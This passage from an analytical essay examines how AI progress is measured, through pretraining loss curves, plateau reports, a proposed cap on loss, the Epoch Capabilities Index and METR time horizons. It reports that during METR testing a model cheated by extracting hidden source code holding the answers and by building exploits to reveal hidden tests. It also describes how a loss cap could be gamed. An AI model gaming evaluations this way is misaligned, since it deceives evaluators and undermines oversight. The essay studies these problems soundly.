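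Mathematics scores changed far more than scores in the other subjects. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear advantage. 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model of this size on about 13 trillion tokens, so the 53.9% in the table is probably far too low for the newest models.

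Reinforcement learning is a likely reason, because programs can check mathematical answers and the compute figures cover only pretraining. Developers may also have trained their models on problems very similar to the test. To check, the team compared 90 leading models' scores on two mathematics tests, one of them a contest from February 2025. Models released after the contest did slightly better on it than expected from their scores on the older test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

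### Do scaling laws describe what users care about?

Sceptics of scaling argue that we can infer very little about future progress from the laws. They say that better next-word prediction is almost worthless to users, who want new abilities, and that no law guarantees new abilities will keep appearing. Language models may be able to do only the kinds of task that occur in their training text. If so, more text will eventually add no new kinds of task, and progress will level off without any sign of this in past scores.

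Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that researchers can test whether errors fall as a power law of compute, but cannot test the claim that new abilities will emerge as errors fall, because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when.

The sceptics are right that a scaling law for loss does not specify which abilities a model will have. But loss is relevant to users, because models with equal loss on the same data also score about equally on tests. The sceptics also go too far in claiming that no regularity governs abilities, since OpenAI forecast most of its programming results and Zhang's boundaries held on four of six benchmarks.

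All these forecasts concerned existing tests, and most relied on weaker models that could already do part of the work. None identified an ability that nobody had thought to test. Pachocki also made the link between new abilities and particular loss values at OpenAI in hindsight. Even if Altman is right that known methods will go very far, researchers can sometimes estimate the next gain on a familiar task but can't tell from the loss curve when a model will be able to do, say, original research.

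Confident predictions of a stall are unreliable for the same reason. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes, on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later scored above chance without any such change, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. In 2022, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still scored at chance on dozens of BIG-bench tasks, and researchers could not tell from a flat score alone which of those tasks more compute would solve.

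## The developers' own loss curves and the reports of a plateau

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than AI companies had expected. According to The Information, some OpenAI employees found that the company's next large model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointment at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Altman posted that "there is no wall".

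The reports soon reached people who study AI policy. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable AI, just when that method "may be hitting a wall" and companies were turning to reasoning.

The public evidence consisted mostly of insiders' impressions, and no company published a loss curve. "Plateau" could also describe very different situations. If loss had stopped falling as compute rose, the scaling laws would have failed. But employees might have been just as disappointed if loss had fallen as predicted and the new model hardly seemed better to use, or if the company had struggled to get a much larger run to work at all.

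OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME contest, compared with 9.3% for its predecessor, GPT-4o, and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small model trained to reason. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o. More pretraining had produced a better model, but o3-mini was far better at mathematics and much cheaper. Many people took this as confirmation of the plateau, but nobody outside OpenAI could check GPT-4.5's loss until the company published it 21 months after the release.

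### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5 in the November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measured them on text from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this text because OpenAI now relies on it most to judge its pretraining. The table gives the values from his post and the abilities he connects to them.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities |
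|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | about 2.2 or less | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began to resolve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he does not claim to know |

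Pachocki extrapolated the 0.68–0.70 window from recent progress, and he gives no theory for why new abilities should appear there.

He lists four problems with loss as a shared measure: different companies' figures are hard to compare, loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it doesn't measure progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The unknown floor makes it hard to say how large the improvement since GPT-4 has been. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the removable loss shrinks as C^(−0.178) when compute is split optimally between model size and data. The table below uses that exponent to convert the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 into an equivalent increase in compute, under different assumptions about the floor.

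| Assumed floor | Share of GPT-4's removable loss now gone | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3 times |
| 0.30 | 25% | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 37% | 13 times |
| 0.65 | 58% | 120 times |

The exponent comes from different text and older models, so the last column is only an illustration. Still, the same measured fall in loss could represent a modest gain or an enormous one. Pachocki expects progress on loss to slow near the floor while each small reduction brings a larger leap in intelligence. If so, a future plateau would be very hard to interpret, because the loss figures alone would not show whether pretraining had stopped improving the models or the models were already predicting the test text almost as well as possible.

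### The flat years

Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. So by this measure, the model at the centre of the plateau reports had the best pretraining of any OpenAI product for about a year. This is strong evidence that loss was still falling with scale. GPT-4.5 was larger and predicted text better, as the scaling laws predict, but it cost too much for what it could do.

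Meanwhile, released models improved faster than before. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* remarks that the faster trend began around the time people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. Epoch AI notes that developers started using more reinforcement learning, having models write out their reasoning, and spending more computation per answer, all within a few months of one another. It found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not focused reinforcement learning on that kind of task.

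Pachocki calls it "stunning" that this one metric largely describes such a wide range of abilities. The flat years fit that view poorly, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss but users could easily tell them apart. His distinction between creating latent abilities in pretraining and drawing them out afterwards can explain this if the base models of 2023 already had abilities that developers took years to draw out. But in that case, a new base model's loss is a poor guide to what people will be doing with it three years later.

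For almost three years, OpenAI's regular models gained little from pretraining, and most of the progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Someone who expects a stall can cite this as evidence that the new methods hid a real plateau.

The weakness of that argument is that OpenAI plotted loss against time, while a scaling law relates loss to compute. The law predicts a flat line if OpenAI used about the same compute for each base model, but it failed badly if each model used ten times as much as the last. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed OpenAI's chart as proof of his title but wished it had training compute on the horizontal axis. His title fits the 2026 models and GPT-4.5 much better than it fits OpenAI's other models from 2023 to 2025.

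A company might hold its loss steady for a while for ordinary reasons. It may use better methods or more compute to reach the same loss with a smaller model that is cheaper to run. It can also build several products on one base model, which would appear on the chart as a row of equal losses. OpenAI has not disclosed how much either contributed.

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) gives a less flattering explanation in *gw's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, describing it as common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the plateau reports were right that something had gone wrong, but the problem was in carrying out the runs and did not show that larger runs had stopped being useful. This only partly supports Altman's claim that known methods will go very far, because a method that works in principle but takes a leading company two years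 to get working again will bring slower progress than the smooth curves suggest.

### The bend of 2026

Two days after Raschka's post, METR published its own analysis of the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

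The factor of seven needs some care because the slow rate, 0.022 a year, averages one sharp early drop with almost three years of very little movement. At that rate, loss would have fallen by 0.07 to 0.09 between GPT-3.5's appearance in 2022 and early 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. If GPT-3.5 is dated from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, that step took under four months, which is faster than the 2026 rate. Two points so close together give a very poor estimate of the slope, but they suggest that OpenAI's loss had fallen this fast before. The history looks more like a quick fall, a long pause and another quick fall than a slow trend that suddenly accelerated.

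Release dates also distort the apparent rate of progress. Suppose a company finishes training two models a year apart, then releases the first after nine months and the second after three. The release dates are only six months apart, so the slope by release date is twice as steep as the slope by training date. A series of quick releases after slow ones would therefore look like faster progress in pretraining.

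Forecasts depend heavily on the slope. Loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months at the recent rate, or in about three years at the old one. At the average rate from GPT-4 to the autumn of 2026, about 0.043 a year, it would take between one and two years. Which rate to use depends on why the curve bent.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord, who had argued that recent gains came mostly from inference, has also raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. One possible cause is the tokenizer, which OpenAI replaced when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large as that of the one used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this difference.

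At a loss of 0.91 per token, GPT-4 has a total loss of 910 on a file of code that the old tokenizer cuts into 1,000 tokens. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is 910/950, or 0.958. The change of tokenizer alone raises the loss per token by 0.048, which is more than two years' progress at METR's slow rate.

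An uncorrected change of tokenizer would therefore have hidden progress in 2024. Removing an error of that size might raise the slow rate from 0.022 to about 0.04 a year. That would make the bend less sharp but would not remove it, because the steep fall came long after GPT-4o. To produce that fall, OpenAI would have had to change tokenizers again, with the opposite effect, and there is no sign that it did.

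Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, announced that the base model of MAI-2 had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the test text. A second developer has reached about the same loss, so OpenAI's low losses are less likely to be due to a peculiarity of its training. But one data point can't confirm a bend in the curve, and Microsoft is too close a partner of OpenAI to be a fully independent check.

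For companies with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggested bits per byte:

bits per byte = (loss per token ÷ ln 2) × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

In the example, if the file is 4,000 bytes long, both tokenizers give 0.33 bits per byte, because the total loss and the number of bytes are the same for both. Bits per byte solves the tokenizer problem, but companies still need a common test text.

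The choice of text is the more serious problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and text collections that represented the years 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth or less of what a leading model takes, so the proportions may differ for OpenAI's models. But if data account for anything like that share of progress, loss on one fixed text is an especially unreliable way to compare a series of models from 2022 to 2026.

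A company that adds more or better code to its training data will lower its loss on code, but some of the gain won't carry over to history or law, so loss on code probably overstates general improvement. Raschka mentions how much code to include as one of the unglamorous questions that pretraining teams work on. OpenAI concedes that its oldest models' ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general ability because of their training data. By 2026, demand for coding agents had given OpenAI a strong reason to change its training mix again.

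OpenAI has also acknowledged that the test set is small. The size matters less because OpenAI tests every model on the same set, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses in the same direction. With so few examples, though, the curve may track only a few styles of programming.

A pure artefact is unlikely, because results in mathematics also improved. According to Pachocki, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and it began getting groundbreaking answers once it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Post-training may also have contributed, so the timing doesn't establish that lower loss was the cause. OpenAI could settle much of the matter by publishing the same models' losses on several other kinds of text.

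### A backlog, or help from AI?

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-running research and investments in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It adds that AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

gw fills in a similar account from public information and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is right around the bend in METR's chart. Five or six months seem to separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months. OpenAI would thus have had time to fix its pretraining, apply two years of ordinary human research, and then scale up in a few overlapping steps with compute it had not yet been able to use.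 gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

The timing supports this account, at least for the start of the bend. A base model released in early 2026 needed months of training, then months of post-training and testing, so its designers must have made their main choices in 2025, when AI systems could do less of the research. AI assistance more plausibly helps explain the models at the end of the curve, and OpenAI also places it there.

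Those who give AI assistance a larger role can point to METR's separate study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found Anthropic's capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist disputes that interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. The slope of OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents for OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's could be the same one-time gain from reasoning training, arriving later.

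That argument can't directly explain OpenAI's loss curve, because loss on base models does not measure reasoning training. But it is still a reason not to infer AI assistance from a bend in the curve alone, since a company's progress has doubled in speed before for reasons unrelated to automated research.

The two accounts predict different things for 2027. A backlog can be used only once, so if gw is right, the annual fall in loss should shrink from 0.156 towards the long-run average of about 0.04, unless OpenAI keeps increasing its compute very quickly. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the fall should stay steep or steepen until models approach the floor. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, by analogy with what he saw in mathematics. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect because deep learning relies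 more on experiments, which take chips and time however good the ideas are.

For now, the backlog is the better-supported explanation. The company's statement, Brockman's remark and the dates all fit it, while the public case for AI assistance at OpenAI consists of one sentence in a footnote. However, all of this comes from people with a stake in how investors and governments see the company, and the steep part of the curve covers only about nine months.

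Even a confirmed backlog wouldn't fully settle Altman's claim about known methods. The two years of research might consist of many small refinements to those methods, or might include a fundamentally new idea. gw calls the work "mundane", but OpenAI hasn't described it.

### Anthropic's curve and the proposal for limits

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic responded with its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling study, presented it next to OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. The curves can't show which company is ahead unless both companies used the same test text and corrected for their tokenizers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has more reservations about using it to limit development.

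Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on a level of loss, combined with other measures, and commit not to go below it until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor what AI systems do. Kaplan regards loss as useful for this purpose but thinks a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They show that a company could cheat with a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model would give every token containing that letter a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its measured loss would be infinite while its abilities were almost intact. An auditor would notice this trick, but there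 are subtler ones, and companies can also change their tokenizer or training objective for legitimate reasons.

Under a limit on loss, companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit were lifted, or if one company broke it, progress could jump back close to its earlier path. Post-training could continue throughout. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still more capable systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay would provide more time and a first standard could be improved later. They would prefer a version that also restricts research on pretraining methods.

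## Benchmark trends across released models

OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish loss curves until late 2026. Most estimates of AI progress come instead from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to each model after its release. A benchmark score reflects everything that contributes to the model's answers, including post-training and the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

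Benchmarks saturate, which makes it hard to track progress on any one of them for long. Once models solve nearly every task, the test no longer separates them, and researchers move to a harder one scored on a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as many separate lines that nobody can join into a long-term trend. It also warns against reading much into a high score. By 2018, language models outscored people on a reading comprehension test, yet they were useless for most tasks.

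### How fast the hard tests fell

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by experts in more than 100 fields. During 2025, the best score rose from about 5% to about 25%, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25%.

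Scores rose even faster on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The sets differ because Epoch AI had meanwhile dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Dropping seven problems explains little of the rise, since the two or three problems solved at launch would still be only about 6% of 43. Corrected answers to the other problems may have mattered more.

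SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, and checks each fix with tests the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that wrote correct code every time might have scored only about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

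Faulty problems in a benchmark lower scores and can make progress seem to stop just below 100%, while leaked answers raise scores because a model can remember a solution instead of working it out. The trend near the top of SWE-bench Verified is therefore poor evidence of whether models are still getting better at programming.

### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins the short lines into a long one. Epoch AI built it from nearly 40 benchmarks, giving each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability. An S-curve links the two:

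expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. If the best models gain 14 points of ability a year, the top score rises from 12% to 88% in about 17 months. Steady growth in ability can therefore look like a long period of little progress, a sudden breakthrough and then a plateau on a single test.

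Models tested on several benchmarks link the old benchmarks to the new ones. A 2024 model might score 85% on an easy benchmark and 15% on a hard one, which shows how much harder the second one is. Epoch AI can then compare a 2022 model tested only on the easy benchmark with a 2026 model tested only on the hard one. This comparison can be no more reliable than the models and benchmarks that link the two.

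Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, a website that charts the index, notes that Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points.

Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then, with high uncertainty for models from before 2023. A later Epoch AI analysis puts the rise since the first reasoning models, in September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, so a lead of one or two points between rival models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

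GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 and 13 months after it. That is about 16 points a year, close to the established rate. OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February, but the index shows no comparable jump. Nor does it show a stall. METR measured the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic on a company version of the index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

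### Testing for acceleration

People can easily mistake noise in a chart for a bend, so Epoch AI tested for acceleration by comparing how well different curves predicted later data. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from the coding test WeirdML. It tried eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test.

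Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI adjusted for the growing number of releases, which can by itself make progress look faster.

WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line fitted its scores best, but Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which limited its power to detect a change in the trend. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. So there is good evidence for acceleration in those subjects but little elsewhere.

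Several upward-bending curves, including a hyperbola, predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up, but it could not determine the growth rate. The hyperbola can fit the same history and give a very different forecast.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI ability in human terms.

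METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times tasks and tests models on them. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people complete in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task six times, using software tools, and a program scores the attempts.

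METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-curve that falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. The log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), are +1.39 for the short tasks and −1.39 for the long ones. A logistic curve is a straight line when log-odds are plotted against the logarithm of task length, so it crosses zero, where success and failure are equally likely, halfway between the two lengths on the logarithmic axis. That midpoint is two hours, which is four times half an hour and a quarter of eight hours. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% horizon is half an hour.

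A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish several times faster. The even odds of success are an average across such tasks, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these rounded values:

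| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon estimates at 16 hours or more, and noted that its tasks can't reliably measure anything higher.

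The doubling time depends on the period measured. In its January 2026 revision, METR estimated 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

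### Too few long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Long tasks are expensive to write and to time. The January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and removed or changed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. A month later, METR described the larger set as nearly saturated.

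A simplified calculation shows how much a few results can change a model's estimated time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and the only longer tasks are ten that take 16 hours. If it completes five of the ten, its horizon is 16 hours. If it completes six, the line through the two points reaches 50% at about 38 hours, and if it completes four, the line reaches 50% at about 10 hours. METR's fit uses all its tasks at once, so a single result has less effect, but the interval for Opus 4.6 still ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reasonably concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

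Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

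Suppose two of the six successes on the 16-hour tasks in the invented example came from cheating. Counting them as successes gives a horizon of 38 hours, counting them as failures gives 10, and leaving them out gives 16. Each choice has a rationale, because a model that cheats may also be able to solve the task honestly, but nobody has seen it do so.

Errors in the analysis affect the trend in time horizons less than the estimated level. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake and lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

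*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human timings, which METR had treated as exact. A consistent error in the timings as large as the variation between individuals would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Including the people who tried and failed would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not affect how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to better people, whose fast times would distort the doubling time by making the long tasks look shorter than they are.

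### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praise METR's tasks but reject its graph's vertical axis, which shows how long tasks take people. The time needed to count the words in a passage depends on its length, and the time needed to answer a question depends on what the person knows. Marcus and Davis argue that someone could assemble two sets of such tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 gets half of each right. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then reflect the choice of tasks. They also ask where songwriting belongs on the axis, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent half a decade on "Hallelujah".

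METR has partly addressed this in its published explanations. To count as a single task, work must be coherent and hard to split up, so METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, counting the words in a very long passage is not a long task. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

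METR also has evidence that the time a task takes people predicts whether models succeed at it, at least within METR's own set of tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original study, reports that models completed almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes and under 10% of those that took more than about four hours. This relation would not exist if human time were as arbitrary as Marcus and Davis suggest.

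Critics are right that the time horizon is specific to a particular collection of tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but horizons at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure also can't be used to identify which two-hour tasks a model will fail, as the GPT-5 results confirm. The critics' objection therefore weakens the claim that a model "can do 12-hour tasks" more than it weakens the trend.

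In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus added that 50% success is a low bar for software that people must rely on. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter but grow at a similar rate. It does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could determine the result. Users who need near-perfect reliability therefore have to infer it from a trend at much lower success rates.

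### The units on the vertical axis

A chart can show that progress is speeding up only if equal distances on its vertical axis stand for equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability meets this condition. An extra degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, but five more percentage points on a test may reflect a minor refinement or an entirely new skill. On this view, benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another.

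Time horizons are measured in real units, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal ratios of human time don't always correspond to equal steps in difficulty for AI. He estimated the relation from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming its shape. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

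This flat stretch makes the progress between GPT-4 and o1 look more impressive than it was. It can't explain the fast growth since then, because o1 already had a 40-minute horizon and later models have advanced through the steeper part of the scale.

The ECI also partly addresses Lewis's point, because one point on the index always represents the same change in the log-odds of success on a given benchmark. But that unit measures test performance, and an index built from other tests could show faster or slower progress over the same period. A claim that AI improved "twice as fast" after 2024 is therefore safe as a description of the index, but much less so as a description of intelligence or usefulness.

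### Tasks that a program can grade

Almost all these tests contain tasks with clear goals and answers that a program can check. Such tasks are easy to score thousands of times, and reinforcement learning works best on them. Benchmarks therefore draw most heavily on the kinds of human work where AI should be improving fastest.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses METR's own account to list what the benchmark leaves out. The tasks involve no other people or agents to coordinate or compete with and rarely require careful use of a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a model that can't complete a clean, well-specified task is unlikely to manage a messier version. But success on clean tasks doesn't show that a model can handle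 messy ones. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result.

The human times are biased in a similar way. METR's contractors came to each task without knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire two hours. An employee who knows the code might need far less time.

For its November update, METR tested models on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A benchmark horizon of 12 hours or more would suggest a much higher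 success rate.

### Extending the line

A scaling experiment holds the method fixed, but developers change it between released models. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra differ in pretraining, post-training, the amount of reasoning per answer and the software tools around the model. A straight line through their scores shows the combined effect of all these changes.

The mix of causes behind benchmark gains has also shifted. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gains of 2025 largely to better techniques rather than larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that improved software reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress in coding came from tools such as code interpreters and programs that check the output. The trend does not guarantee that another source of progress will take over when one runs out.

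The trend line is still a reasonable starting point for a short forecast, because it reflects how quickly developers have found the next improvement. Anyone who predicts a stall within months should name an input that is about to run short or a method that has stopped working. METR says that it has seen no slowing in time horizons, but also that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential and that small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

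Extrapolating past trends has also underestimated progress. GPT-4 scored about 126 on the ECI in March 2023. At the old rate of 8 points a year, the top score would have been about 154 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Forecasters could not have predicted the arrival of reasoning models from the earlier scores.

For longer forecasts, the choice of trend line matters more than the latest measurement. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or about 11 months at the rate since 2024 and two years at the rate since 2019. At the faster rate, it would take 15 months from the low end of the model's interval, 5 hours, and 4 months from the high end, 66 hours. All these estimates assume that whatever drove the doublings continues, which depends partly on how much more text, chips, power and money developers can obtain.

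## Whether text, chips, power and money can keep growing

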